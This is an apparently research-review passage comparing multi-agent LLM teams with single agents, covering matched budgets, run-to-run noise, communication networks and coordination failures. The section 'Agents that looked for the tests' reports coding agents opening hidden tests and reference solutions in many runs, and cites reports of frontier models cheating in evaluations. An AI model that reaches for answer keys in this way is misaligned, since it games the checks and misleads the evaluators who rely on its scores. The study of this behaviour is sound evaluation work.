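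The single agent talked to the customer, read the policy and used the database itself. The team divided this work among three agents running on the same model. An orchestrator planned and spoke to the customer, a database agent carried out the orchestrator's instructions, and a policy advisor answered the orchestrator's questions about the rules. This is the centralised architecture adapted to a conversation. An independent team would have been hard to adapt, because each agent would have needed its own conversation with the customer.

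Yang and Shi enforced the token budget more strictly than Kim and colleagues had. All the agents in a conversation shared one budget, which covered every token they wrote, including hidden reasoning. Tokens that agents read did not count. In a pilot, the single agent read 57 tokens for each one it wrote, so if reading had counted, most of the team's budget would have gone to reading the same instructions several times.

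To set the token limit, they first ran the single agent without one. They found the number of tokens that three-quarters of its conversations stayed within and allowed the team four times as many. For GPT-5 mini on the retail tasks, the limit was 73,176 tokens, four times 18,294. The team received a notice to finish when few tokens remained, and the conversation ended if the budget ran out. The limit was fairly generous, since no single-agent conversation used for calibration had exceeded it.

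The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and task type that passed the basic technical checks, and tied in the other. In the main analysis, which covered 12 combinations, the average loss was 28 percentage points (95% interval 12 to 44). On the telecom tasks, Gemini 3 Flash scored 91.3% alone and 10.7% as a team.

Losses above 45% fit the rule, but they would also fit the view that single agents always win. Only cases below 45% can distinguish between the two, and only two cases were clearly below it. Both were on telecom tasks, and the team lost 13 points in one and 22 in the other. The table shows these two cases, the one case whose interval straddled 45%, and two further experiments.

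| Model and tasks | Single agent | Team with limit | Team without limit | Single agent that plans and reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, telecom | 32.7% | 19.3% | 22.7% | 27.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, telecom | 34.0% | 12.0% | 34.7% | 36.0% |
| GPT-5 nano, airline | 42.7% | 45.3% | 44.0% | 45.3% |

With the limit removed, the Gemini team did as well as the single agent, but the team then wrote 5.5 times as many tokens in a typical conversation. The final column shows one agent that planned and reviewed each action under the same budget as the team. It did about as well as the ordinary single agent and beat the team in both telecom cases, so planning and reviewing alone do not seem to have caused the losses.

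Across the 13 combinations, conversations that ran out of budget accounted for 74% of the average loss. The teams also did not clearly reduce improper changes to the database, a benefit that might have justified using them. Single agents made such changes in 55 of 1,950 conversations and teams in 43, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The number of conversations that failed because the agents never made a required change rose from 126 with single agents to 268 with teams.

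### What the test leaves unsettled

The team's database agent carried out only 25% of the orchestrator's orders to change data exactly as written, far below the 90% minimum Yang and Shi had set in advance. Only the database agent could see the tool definitions, so the orchestrator often named tools that did not exist or specified the wrong inputs. The database agent corrected some of these orders and refused or diverted 41% of them.

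Their plan called for fixing the defect and rerunning the main experiment. They built the fix, which showed the tool definitions to the orchestrator, and in a small trial it raised the share of orders carried out as written to 72% (13 of 18). But they did not do the rerun, which they report as a deviation from the plan. A company could easily build a team with the same defect, and poor information-sharing is a real drawback of dividing work. Still, the 28-point loss is specific to this team and probably overstates what a better-designed one would lose. The comparison with the agent that plans and reviews has the same problem, because that agent could see the tool definitions and the orchestrator could not.

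Nor could the study settle whether team gains decline as models become more capable. Estimating this is harder than it looks, because the gain is the team's score minus the single agent's. If the single agent gets lucky, its score rises and the gain falls by the same amount. Yang and Shi show that a simple regression of the gain on the baseline would approach a slope of

λβ − (1 − λ),

where β is the true slope and λ is the share of the variation in measured baselines that reflects real differences. If λ is 0.9 and capability has no effect at all (β = 0), the regression will still find a slope of −0.1.

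To avoid this, the researchers measured a model's capability on the two types of task other than the one being analysed. The estimated slope was −0.41, which would mean that a model 10 points more capable loses about 4 more points by working as a team. However, the 95% interval runs from −1.51 to +0.68, so the results are compatible with a steep decline, no relationship or an increase. The researchers had planned to detect a slope as small as 0.20, but the results varied far more between combinations of model and task than they had expected.

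The choice of simulated customer may also matter. On the airline tasks, a team of GPT-5 nano agents tied the single agent with Yang and Shi's first simulator, but beat it by 10 points when they switched to the benchmark's default model. The single agent's score also fell to 37.3%, so this case fits the rule. This was the study's only clear gain among many comparisons, and the change from the first simulator was small enough to be due to chance.

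The test shows that developers cannot safely apply the 45% threshold to customer service. It is much weaker evidence about the original benchmarks, or about teams in general. Kim and colleagues checked their rule against the best of four team designs, while Yang and Shi tried only one, so another design might have outperformed a single agent where this one did worse.

### What other matched-budget studies found

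Several other studies have given teams and single agents comparable resources, and Yang and Shi report that the single agent is usually competitive in them. Tran and Kiela (2026) fixed the number of reasoning tokens available for multi-step questions and found that a single agent was best or tied for best at every budget except the smallest. Wang and colleagues (2024) found that self-consistency, in which one model answers the same question several times and the most common answer wins, often beats debate at equal cost. Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) compared self-consistency with teams that software had designed automatically. The teams cost up to ten times as much and mostly did worse, except on one set of difficult mathematics problems.

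Three of the studies that Yang and Shi cite also support the broader idea behind the threshold, finding that the advantage of teams shrinks as models improve. Another found a lower limit below which small models cannot collaborate effectively. If both findings hold, teams would help most in a middle range of model ability, and a rule with a single cut-off would miss the lower end of that range.

These studies define an equal budget differently. Tran and Kiela count reasoning tokens, Wang and colleagues count everything a model reads and writes, and Jwalapuram and colleagues compare dollar costs after the fact. The definition can change whether a team beats a single agent, because agents in a team use much of their budget reading one another's messages. Yang and Shi did not count reading toward the budget, but it was still billed, and the team cost 1.4 to 3.1 times as much as the single agent.

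A single agent is therefore the sensible default when money or computation is limited. The best case for a team is work like the Finance Agent questions, where agents can research separate parts at the same time, although even there the budgets were not clearly equal. In customer service, it may also be worthwhile to add one agent that checks proposed actions against the conversation and the company's policy. Yang and Shi cite work by Kang and colleagues (2026) in which adding such an agent raised the share of airline tasks solved in all four attempts by 6 to 12 percentage points, but that comparison did not hold computation equal.

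## How much two identical systems differ by chance

Two copies of the same system usually score differently on the same tasks, and the size of this chance difference is called the noise floor. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy measured it on a customer-service benchmark after finding that neither of two ways of passing information between agents helped. Their measurements are a good reason to doubt small gains from a single comparison, although the noise floor they found applies only to benchmarks of similar size and difficulty.

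### Comparing channels before they carry anything

The experiment used 100 retail tasks from τ²-bench, the benchmark that Yang and Shi also used. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, played both the agent and the customer. Each system attempted every task twice. If the first attempt failed, the software saved its last three tool calls for the agent making the second attempt.

Kaliyev and Maryanskyy compared three versions of the system. The first did not use the saved calls. The second, the summary channel ("pull" in the paper), listed them in the agent's instructions. The third, the warning channel ("intercept"), added a warning to a tool's reply whenever the agent repeated a saved call exactly. The agents worked one at a time, so the experiment tests only whether one agent's failure helps the next agent at the same task.

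On the first attempt, there were no saved calls to pass on, so neither channel did anything. The version without a channel solved 54 of the 100 tasks, the summary version 62 and the warning version 44. On the second attempt, all three solved 54. Averaging the two attempts would have given the summary channel 58% and the warning channel 49%, a 9-point gap due entirely to the first attempt.

To check that the three versions were equivalent on the first attempt, the researchers read the code and confirmed that each would send the model the same instructions, tool list and settings. They also compared SHA-256 hashes, short fingerprints that change if any byte of the data changes, of four parts of the opening request on ten tasks. All 40 hashes matched across the versions, as did 30 live requests to the simulated customer. These checks covered only the opening of each conversation and a small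 sample of tasks. The researchers consider the comparison between no channel and the warning channel the cleanest, because the summary channel's code still ran on every turn, though it left the text unchanged.

### Why identical requests get different answers

The researchers set the temperature to 0, but hosted models still vary at that setting. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) attributes this to servers processing many users' requests together. The number of requests affects the order in which the server adds numbers, and that order can change the result because computers round. For example, adding 0.1 to an enormous number and then subtracting the enormous number gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. Other users' traffic can therefore slightly change the model's estimates and change which of two almost equally likely tokens it picks.

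Thinking Machines sent the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman to an open model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and received 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With software that kept the order of additions fixed, all 1,000 responses were the same. That software was slower. In a separate test, it took 42 seconds to do a job that normally took 26.

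A small difference in wording matters more when an agent acts on what it has written. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two attempts to fix the same software problem at temperature 0. The agent's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, then one attempt continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the problem. In customer service tests, the simulated customer can vary too, so two agents may receive different opening messages.

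### The sign test

Kaliyev and Maryanskyy compared the versions task by task. This pairing largely removes the effect of task difficulty, because both versions will usually succeed on a very easy task and fail on a very hard one. On the first attempts, the version without a channel did better on 21 tasks, the warning version did better on 11, and the two tied on 68. The gap is (21 − 11) / 100, or 10 percentage points.

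A sign test ignores the ties and asks how often chance alone would split the other 32 tasks at least this unevenly. If the versions are equivalent, each of those tasks is equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss:

p = 2 × P(at least 21 heads in 32 tosses) ≈ 2 × 0.055 = 0.11.

The factor of 2 accounts for equally uneven splits in the other direction. So a gap this large would appear in about one in nine comparisons between identical systems. Because the researchers made three comparisons, they had three chances to find a large gap by luck. They therefore multiplied each p-value by three (the Bonferroni correction), which raises 0.11 to 0.33. With 32 untied tasks, the split would have to be at least 24 to 8, a gap of 16 points, to be significant after correction.

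The comparison between the two channels passed that test, favouring the summary channel by 27 tasks to 9 with a corrected p-value of 0.012. The researchers at first suspected that the summary channel's code was affecting the agent. They then ran all 100 tasks again.

| Comparison | First round: wins, losses, ties | Gap (points) | Second round: wins, losses, ties | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
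| No channel against warning | 21, 11, 68 | +10 | 13, 13, 74 | 0 |
| Summary against no channel | 18, 10, 72 | +8 | 15, 18, 67 | −3 |
| Summary against warning | 27, 9, 64 | +18 | 18, 21, 61 | −3 |

In the second round, the 18-point advantage became a 3-point disadvantage, and the researchers withdrew the suggestion that the summary channel had an effect of its own. They call the two rounds "seeds", but the model's interface does not accept a random seed, so the second round was just a repeat. Combining both rounds leaves a gap of 7.5 points and a corrected p-value of 0.32.

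Before correction, the p-value for the 27-to-9 split was only 0.004, which is surprisingly low for a fluke. This may be because the coin-toss model treats tasks as independent, when all the tasks in a round may share the same server conditions. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) mentions that pass rates seem to vary with the time of day, although Anthropic has not formally measured this. If shared conditions are the cause, repeating an evaluation on another day is a better safeguard than a stricter significance threshold.

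### How large is the noise floor?

The six gaps in the table range from −3 to +18 points. Their signs mean little, because listing two equivalent systems in the opposite order turns +18 into −18. The researchers combined the two rounds and calculated 95% confidence intervals for the average gap. They used the upper ends of these intervals as the noise floor, which was 12 points for the cleanest comparison and about 15 for the two channels.

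These numbers depend heavily on the size of the benchmark. If two equivalent systems get different outcomes on a share d of n tasks, the gap between their scores has a standard deviation of roughly

√(d / n).

In the cleanest comparison, outcomes differed in 58 of 200 pairs, so d is 0.29. With 100 tasks, the standard deviation of the chance gap is √(0.29 / 100), or 5.4 points, and about 95% of chance gaps should be within 11 points of zero. With 1,000 similar tasks, about 95% should be within about 3 points.

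This largely reconciles the finding with the smaller standard deviations, 0.7 to 1.8 points, that Bjarnason and colleagues measured on 500 coding problems. A standard deviation of 5.4 points for the gap between two runs implies 3.8 points for a single run, or 1.7 if the benchmark had 500 tasks instead of 100.

Kaliyev and Maryanskyy emphasise that their floor does not transfer to other settings. They also tried 30 airline tasks with Haiku, where the gaps were about zero, and 30 retail tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, where they ranged from 3.3 to 20 points. But with 30 tasks and the same rate of disagreement, chance gaps of up to 19 points would be normal, so these samples are too small to show how the floor differs between settings. In a separate check, they repeated 30 tasks with an unchanged system, and the scores differed by at most one task. They concluded that randomness in the model's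 interface contributes no more than 3 points, but 30 tasks are also too few to establish that limit.

There are better reasons to expect the floor to vary. A system that usually succeeds has less room to vary than one that succeeds half the time. Consistent with this, *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found less variation between repeated runs in configurations with higher scores. Success rates can change with the simulated customer. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a paper on training a language model, reports that one of the models it tested solved 57.0% of the retail tasks with one customer and 80.7% with another.

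### Ten published gains

Kaliyev and Maryanskyy compare their floor with ten gains reported for coordination designs and find that seven are below 12 points. CA-MCP, Terrarium and AgentVerse each gained between 1 and 3 points, AutoGen and Silo-Bench about 6, MetaGPT less than 10, and Reflexion 11 on programming problems. A travel-planning study reported a gain of 13.5 points, which is inside the band from 12 to 15. Only two gains were higher, at 17.5 points in the same travel study and 22 for Reflexion in a simulated household.

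The paper's abstract refers to ten "architectures", but the ten results come from eight papers, and Reflexion uses a single agent that learns from its own failures. CA-MCP's gain is in BERTScore, which rates how similar two texts are, so it cannot be compared directly with a percentage of tasks solved. The benchmarks also have different numbers of tasks, which changes how large a gap chance alone would produce.

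The researchers acknowledge most of this. They call the list illustrative, accept that any of the gains may be real, and concede that it compares results across settings in the way they argue against. The fair conclusion is that a gain of a few points needs a repeated comparison in its own setting before anyone relies on it, not that the seven designs don't work.

### Counting only the attempts where coordination was possible

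Averages that include attempts with an inactive channel can hide a real effect or suggest a false one. To avoid this, the researchers propose a measure called coordination-active pass^k. Ordinary pass^k is the share of tasks that a system solves in all of k attempts. The new measure includes only attempts that began with something in the shared store, which here means second attempts at tasks where the first attempt failed. The researchers compared two versions only on tasks that both had failed the first time.

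Ordinary pass^k helps a developer decide whether to deploy the whole system, while the restricted measure shows only whether coordination helped in cases where it could.

| Comparison | Tasks | Success on second attempt | Wins, losses, ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary against warning | 29 | 28% against 28% | 5, 5, 19 |
| Summary against no channel | 28 | 14% against 29% | 2, 6, 20 |
| Warning against no channel | 35 | 20% against 34% | 6, 11, 18 |

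Both channels did slightly worse than no channel, but each comparison had only 8 to 17 pairs that were not ties. Even without correcting for multiple comparisons, a significant result would have required 9 wins out of 10 in the first row, 8 out of 8 in the second and 13 out of 17 in the third. The test could therefore have missed a moderate benefit or harm.

Agents still solved about a third of the tasks they had previously failed when they had no channel. Without this comparison, a study that gave agents information about earlier failures and counted recoveries would overestimate the channel's effect, because agents solve some of those tasks just by retrying.

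The restricted measure doesn't remove randomness, although the researchers suggest it filters out most sources of randomness. The model and the simulated customer vary just as much on the second attempt, and the sample is much smaller. The researchers also applied the measure to data they had already collected, so it was not a fully pre-registered test.

Better channels might also do more. The saved calls were the last three before the failure, but a language model judged that the mistake came earlier in 77% of 30 failures. The warning channel also needed an exact match, so a failed attempt to cancel one shipped order produced no warning about cancelling another. In the 30-task test with Sonnet 4.5, 73% of second attempts succeeded with either channel, compared with 50% without one. The advantage of the summary channel was not significant after correction, and the researchers plan a follow-up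 with at least 250 tasks.

By their calculation, that would be about enough for a paired comparison to detect a 10-point difference, which takes 249 tasks. Detecting a 5-point difference would take 1,003. The retail benchmark has only 114 tasks, so a single pass through it can reliably detect only differences of about 15 points or more.

### Variation in other agent benchmarks

*WatchPoint* (2026) provides an independent check with the same design. It tests a system that gives coding agents feedback only after a failed first attempt, so the feedback cannot affect that attempt. The experimenters ran the agent with and without the system at temperature 0, and the first attempt succeeded in one run but failed in the other on 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%). Judging by the logs, the differences probably came from ordinary software causes, such as web servers that started slowly, commands that timed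 out and files listed in a different order. Changes in the hosted model could also have contributed.

Stable total scores can hide this variation. In *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests agents on parts of web pages such as sliders, one agent scored 52.5% in each of two runs, but its outcome changed on 17.3% of the tasks. Newer models also vary between runs. *AgentPersonaBench* (2026) ran two GPT-6 models three times on each task. Agreement between runs, measured by Cohen's kappa, was about 0.46 for conversations and at least 0.63 for web and app tasks. The paper still describes overall comparisons between models as reliable.

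The effect of chance can also exceed the differences researchers want to study. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, about 54% of the variation in scores came from differences between repeated runs of the same configuration. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared six combinations of agent and model, and found that a typical combination's scores varied more from run to run (a standard deviation of 0.0107 on their scale) than the six average scores varied from one another (0.0095).

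Some of the unwanted variation comes from hardware settings rather than chance. Anthropic ran the same model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with different memory and processor limits, and its success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones. Repeating the evaluation under the same limits would not reveal that difference. Anthropic recommends being sceptical of gaps below 3 percentage points unless evaluators have documented and matched the hardware settings.

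Most of these studies tested single agents, and the coding-team measurements that failed to reproduce between collections suggest that teams may vary more. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) took an affordable precaution that would also work for teams. It ran each of eight baseline settings three times to measure how much the results varied by chance, then judged changes to the agents against that variation. It ran most modified agents only once, but repeated nine settings to check that the changes had not made the results more variable.

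## Recording who tells whom what: 1,902 runs of AI coding teams

Most of the studies described so far judge a team by its final score. Destefanis and Aste recorded the coordination itself in 1,902 runs and examined how messages and file operations changed with the team's size, structure and task.

### Turning a run into a network

The instrument converts each log into a temporal network, a set of points (nodes) joined by timestamped arrows (edges). Each node is an agent or a file, and each edge is one message, file write or file read.

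Suppose the three agents writing the invoice program work as follows. The orders agent messages the other two to propose a data format, and the pricing agent replies with a question. The orders agent then writes its file and messages the pricing agent that it is ready. The pricing agent reads that file and writes its own, which the invoice agent reads before writing the last file. This network has six nodes (three agents and three files) and nine edges: four messages, three writes and two reads.

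Each edge also has an estimated token count. For a message, the estimate is one token per four characters. For a file operation, it is an equal share of the tokens the agent wrote in that turn, so an agent that writes 600 tokens and uses two tools adds 300 to each edge. Because the two methods differ, the researchers use the estimates only to see which channel a team relies on. They use the model's reported token counts for a run's total.

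To find lasting working relationships, the researchers link two agents if either sent the other at least two messages. In the example, only the orders and pricing agents are linked. The mean degree, or average number of links per agent, is (1 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 0.67. It would be 2 if every agent were linked to every other.

The network leaves out the messages' content. It would show that the orders agent sent a message after the pricing agent asked a question, but not whether the message answered it. The researchers had to read transcripts to find that out.

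### Two tasks and three design choices

Both tasks involve writing synthetic Python programs. In the distributed task, each agent holds a fragment of one specification, and the team must combine the fragments. In the chained task, each agent owns one or more consecutive steps of a calculation, and each step uses the previous step's output. The researchers also built longer chains of eight and sixteen steps.

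They varied three things that a developer would have to decide:

- Team size was two, four or eight agents, with sixteen on the longest chain.
- Structure was either flat or had a coordinator, meaning that one agent's prompt told it that it was in charge.
- File policy forbade, allowed or required files for coordination. Teams always had to write the program itself.

In some runs, two agents also received contradictory rules. In every configuration, any agent could message any other. The researchers used a fixed set of tests to judge whether each run succeeded, 22 for the distributed task and 25 for the main chained task. Most configurations had ten runs, and the researchers collected runs of the flat configurations twice.

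### Why messaging grows, and where it stops

The table shows averages for flat teams in one collection of the distributed task, without contradictory rules and with files allowed. All 30 runs succeeded, so the scores alone would show no difference between the three team sizes.

| Agents | Possible sender-recipient pairs | Messages | Messages per pair | File writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 6.1 | 3.05 | 3.0 |
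| 4 | 12 | 28.5 | 2.38 | 4.5 |
| 8 | 56 | 71.3 | 1.27 | 6.9 |

A team of n agents has n(n − 1) sender-recipient pairs, so messaging grows roughly with the square of team size if everyone talks to everyone. Destefanis and Aste fit the formula

messages ∝ n^b,

where b is the growth exponent. It is 1 if messages grow in proportion to the team and 2 if they grow with its square. On the main chained task, b was 1.92, which means that doubling the team multiplied messages by nearly four.

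Much of this growth came from pairs of agents contacting each other for the first time, though the network doesn't record what they said. In one collection of the distributed task, 90% of the pairs that ever exchanged a message had done so within the first fifth of the messaging period. In the other collection, eight-agent teams took about three-fifths of the period to reach 90%.

Overstaffing may explain some of the increase between teams of four and teams of eight. The main tasks had four parts, so when the specification was divided cleanly, four of the eight agents had no part to work on.

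The longer chains avoid this problem because every agent had at least one step. On the sixteen-step chain, teams of four, eight and sixteen agents sent an average of 21.4, 47.0 and 46.8 messages, so doubling the team from eight to sixteen did not increase messaging. Message growth slowed similarly between four and eight agents on the eight-step chain, but with ten runs per size the slowdown was not statistically significant. Nobody ran the distributed task with sixteen agents, so messaging might keep growing there.

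Destefanis and Aste attribute the plateau to a change in how agents addressed each other. As teams grew from eight to sixteen agents, messages to one named agent fell from 34.6 to 12.2 per run, while broadcasts to the whole team rose from 12.3 to 34.0. They conclude that adding agents eventually creates no extra messaging work, but this is true only of sending. The totals imply that a broadcast counts as one message however many agents receive it. If every broadcast reaches everyone else, deliveries rose from about 121 per run (34.6 + 7 × 12.3) to about 522 (12.2 + 15 × 34.0), so agents had far more to read.

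### Dense and sparse networks

The two tasks produced different networks even when the teams were the same size. These are the mean degrees for flat teams, again without contradictory rules and with files allowed:

| Agents | Maximum possible | Distributed task | Chained task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 3 | 2.92 | 1.57 |
| 8 | 7 | 5.47 | 2.99 |

On the distributed task, nearly every agent communicated with nearly every other, because any fragment of the specification could affect any other. On the chained task, an agent mainly needed to agree on data formats with the agents working on neighbouring steps. The researchers also measured clustering, the share of cases in which two partners of the same agent also communicated with each other. With eight agents, clustering was 0.81 on the distributed task and 0.38 on the chained task.

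With sixteen agents on the longest chain, the mean degree was 0.28 out of a possible 15. This figure makes the team look more disconnected than it was, because broadcasts don't create links and 12 of the 20 runs that allowed files used only broadcasts.

Neither task produced a hub, an agent through which a large share of the messages passed. The researchers looked for hubs with a disparity filter, which keeps a channel only if it carries far more of an agent's traffic than it would if that traffic were spread evenly. With eight agents, the filter kept 0 of 1,170 channels on the distributed task and 2 of 1,077 on the chained task.

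However, the standard version of the filter would keep nothing in a perfect star, where the coordinator talks equally to all the others and they talk only to the coordinator. The dense networks in the table show that flat teams on the distributed task didn't form stars, but they don't include the teams with a coordinator.

Hubs can form under other rules. In *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026), four identical agents could each read one message or give that allowance to another agent. In about a third of cases, one agent collected enough allowances to read every fact. The limit on reading gave these agents a reason to pool their allowances, whereas Destefanis and Aste's agents could message anyone at any time.

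### When shared files save money

An agent needs seven direct messages to tell seven others something, but it can write to a shared file once. On the distributed task, requiring coordination files instead of just allowing them reduced output tokens by about 25% with four agents and 42% with eight. At list prices, the output cost of an eight-agent run fell from roughly $4.30 to $2.50. Most of the tokens used came from agents rereading their earlier context on every turn, and these fell from about 10.5 million to 6.6 million per run.

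On the chained task, the same requirement increased output tokens by about 17% at four agents and 10% at eight. Those teams already passed their work along in files, so the requirement only gave them more to write and read. With sixteen agents, it raised tokens per run from 333,000 to 578,000, and every run succeeded with or without it.

Teams on the chained task also used files without being required to. When every step needed the same constant, the researchers expected agents to broadcast it, and predicted that the share of messages addressed to one agent would drop by 15 points. It fell only from 28.3% to 24.2%, and the teams wrote the constant into a file. A developer can therefore check a few traces before setting a rule. Requiring files is likely to help if agents keep repeating the same information in messages.

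*AECP* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a stricter form of written coordination, using different models. Its agents could communicate only through structured records of findings and agreed interfaces. Their average test pass rate was 28.2% higher than that of teams that exchanged ordinary messages, and they took 16.5% less time. The software also delivered relevant records when an agent opened the matching code, and it rejected code that broke an agreement, so the gains can't be attributed to writing things down alone.

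### A rounding rule split between two agents

The clearest coordination failure occurred on the eight-step invoice chain. Step 7 calculated tax and was supposed to pass it on unrounded. Step 8 formatted the invoices and was supposed to round every figure once, at the end. Rounding earlier can change the total. If three items each carry 1.4 pence of tax, rounding them separately gives 3 pence, while adding them first gives 4.2 pence, which rounds to 4.

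Teams of two and teams of four agents each succeeded in nine of ten runs. In those teams, one agent owned both step 7 and step 8 and could see the whole rule. In teams of eight, each agent owned one step, and the owners of steps 7 and 8 each had only half of the rule. All ten eight-agent runs failed at the boundary between those two steps, although the agents discussed rounding in every run. Each agent's own step was correct, and the finished program ran without an error message.

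Chance can't plausibly explain a fall from nine successes to none. The fine division of work can't either, since the sixteen-agent teams on the longest chain also had one step per agent, and all 20 of their runs with optional files succeeded. Destefanis and Aste conclude that every interface between agents needs an owner. This is a sensible precaution, but they did not test it by giving an eight-agent team an owner for that boundary. Showing both agents the complete rule might have worked just as well.

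Other experiments suggest that teams use many tokens on problems at such boundaries, but it is unclear how often the boundaries cause failures in ordinary work. Xue and colleagues estimated that incompatible decisions at the boundaries between modules accounted for 22.2% of the tokens used by teams with ordinary messaging. The figure is approximate because a language model labelled the work.

In *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, Xia, Wu and Park (2026) measured how often two changes to a program work separately but fail together. On tasks built so that one change altered something the other relied on, this happened in 105 of 108 runs. On pairs of real, reviewed changes to Django, a widely used web framework, it happened in 1 of 834. Neither figure shows how often unreviewed parallel work fails, because the researchers deliberately created the conflicts in the first set, and human developers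 had probably already removed most conflicts from the second.

### Agents that looked for the tests

A team's score is evidence of coordination only if the team solved the task without seeing the answers. In the main collection, the software did not confine agents to their own working folders. Agents opened the hidden tests in 234 runs and the reference solution in 77. The prompts contained no instruction to look for these files and no rule against it, and the agents openly reported what they had found.

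Destefanis and Aste then ran eight-agent teams on the distributed task another 244 times, after moving the grading material and leaving harmless placeholders in its place. In 80% of these sealed runs, at least one agent opened the placeholder for the tests. If agents acted independently, a rate of about 18% per agent would produce this result, since 1 − (1 − 0.18)^8 ≈ 0.80. They probably did not act independently, because they could message each other.

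For a sense of scale, The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports cheating rates from 7.8% to 14.1% for individual models in cybersecurity tests. Those figures cover a wider range of behaviour on different tasks, so they aren't directly comparable.

Destefanis and Aste describe the searches as an unprompted tendency to look for the answer key. The agents may instead have been exploring the project, since programmers often read a project's tests before changing its code, and these agents also opened placeholders for other agents' prompts in 66% of sealed runs. The motive makes no difference to the validity of a test. NIST, the US standards agency, similarly treats a breach of the evaluator's intent as the problem, whatever the model understood. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute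 (AISI), explains that a model may appear to have a capability when it has only exploited the test.

The searches also affected the network. With eight agents, the average run on the distributed task had 38.8 file reads, but only about 15 were of files in the team's own workspace. A researcher who didn't check which files the agents had opened would have counted the rest as coordination.

### Contradictory rules and a coordinator in name

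A coordinator should help most in runs with contradictory rules, because someone has to choose between them. In the distributed task, the agents disagreed about whether an order with a quantity of zero was valid. The tests silently enforced the stricter rule, that it was invalid. A team could therefore settle the disagreement efficiently and still fail by choosing the other rule.

More communication did not reliably solve the problem. Flat teams of two failed in 37% of runs, although they used the same channels as everyone else. At four agents, as described earlier, a small apparent advantage for the coordinator was easily explained by chance. The results at eight agents show how much the conclusion depends on keeping the tests out of reach:

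| File policy | Flat, original runs | Coordinator, original runs | Flat, sealed runs | Coordinator, sealed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | 20 of 20 | 6 of 10 | 20 of 30 | 21 of 32 |
| Allowed | 18 of 20 | 8 of 10 | 26 of 31 | 23 of 31 |
| Required | 18 of 20 | 9 of 10 | 23 of 30 | 25 of 30 |

In the original runs, a coordinator seemed to hurt teams when files were forbidden, and the difference was significant even after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.046). The difference disappeared in the sealed runs. Across all three file policies, sealed teams succeeded in 69 of 91 runs without a coordinator and 69 of 93 with one. The 95% interval for the coordinator's effect was about −14 to +11 percentage points, which rules out a large benefit, but a coordinator might still help or hurt by around 10 points.

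The flat teams' overall success rate fell from 93% to 76% once they could no longer read the tests (p ≈ 0.01). Some of the original successes may therefore have come from reading the tests to learn which rule they enforce. The evidence is mixed, because teams with a coordinator did about equally well in both sets of runs (77% and 74%), and results on this task varied between collections for other reasons.

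In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found a much larger loss from dividing conflicting work. They gave two agents requests that clashed in the same piece of real software but could both be satisfied by a careful joint design. A single Claude Opus 4.8 agent with both requests succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 16% for two agents working in parallel without knowing about each other. Giving the two agents a message channel recovered only a small part of the loss. They usually discussed the right things, but they read messages late or did not do what they had agreed. When the researchers gave the single agent the tests, its success rate rose to 98%, which shows how much access to tests can inflate a score.

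In Destefanis and Aste's study, only the coordinator's own prompt mentioned its role, and the software gave it no special control over messages or work. The result is therefore weak evidence about leaders with real powers, and the evidence on those is mixed. @IT's *GPT、Claude、Gemini「理想の上司」は？* reports that teams whose leader assigned the work scored 61.8% on a programming benchmark, compared with 52.1% for a single agent, but cost four to seven times as much. In *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026) found that giving a manager the power to demand revisions made business reports slightly worse.

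### Which measurements reproduced

The researchers collected data on the flat configurations twice, which gave 27 pairs of message averages for each task. On the chained task, no pair differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons, and the growth exponents were 1.92 and 1.93. On the distributed task, 13 of the 27 pairs differed significantly, and the exponents were 1.76 and 2.44. In one eight-agent configuration, teams used an average of 18.0 files per run in one collection and 4.3 in the other. Elapsed time is probably not the cause, because the interval between collections was longer for the chained task. Destefanis and Aste attribute the difference to agents' freedom to organise themselves on the distributed task.

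Requiring files again reduced messages in the sealed runs, from 119 to 21 per run on the version without contradictory rules. But 119 is well above the 71.3 recorded earlier with files allowed, so a developer could rely on the requirement to reduce messages without knowing how many to expect.

The network measures also explained only about a tenth of the variation in success. Runs with more messages and file writes failed more often, but that may be because teams in trouble have more to discuss and repair. Researchers would need to show that network patterns early in a run predict later failure before using them as a warning.

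Before collecting the data, the researchers set a rule for when a configuration needed more runs. The rule flagged 93 of the 172 main configurations, but they did not add runs to any of them, reasoning that their main comparisons combined several configurations. They disclose this, but without the extra runs, the averages for many individual configurations are imprecise.

All of the runs used one model, one software environment and small synthetic programs. The log also misses files that agents opened or changed through the shell, the text interface for giving commands to the computer. In ten runs, an agent created the finished program that way, so the network showed no write. For the same reason, the log could confirm only that no agent in the sealed runs had reached the real tests through the recorded file tools.

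## How instructions and team structure change group behaviour

Destefanis and Aste found that requiring shared files could reduce messages among coding agents, and that naming one agent as coordinator made no clear difference to success. To learn which changes matter, researchers have to separate the effects of the text agents receive from the effects of how the software arranges their work. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 have changed both, often altering how agents behaved but much less often showing that a group succeeded more.

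### Measuring the quality of instructions

If developers judge instructions only by whether the team succeeds, they can't use instruction quality to explain the success. They need measures they can apply before the team runs. Four such measures are useful, and the invoice program illustrates each one.

| Measure | What to count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Share of the decisions the task requires that the instructions settle | Do they give the currency, date format and rounding rule? |
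| Consistency | Pairs of rules that no program can satisfy together | One agent's rules accept an order for zero items and another's reject it |
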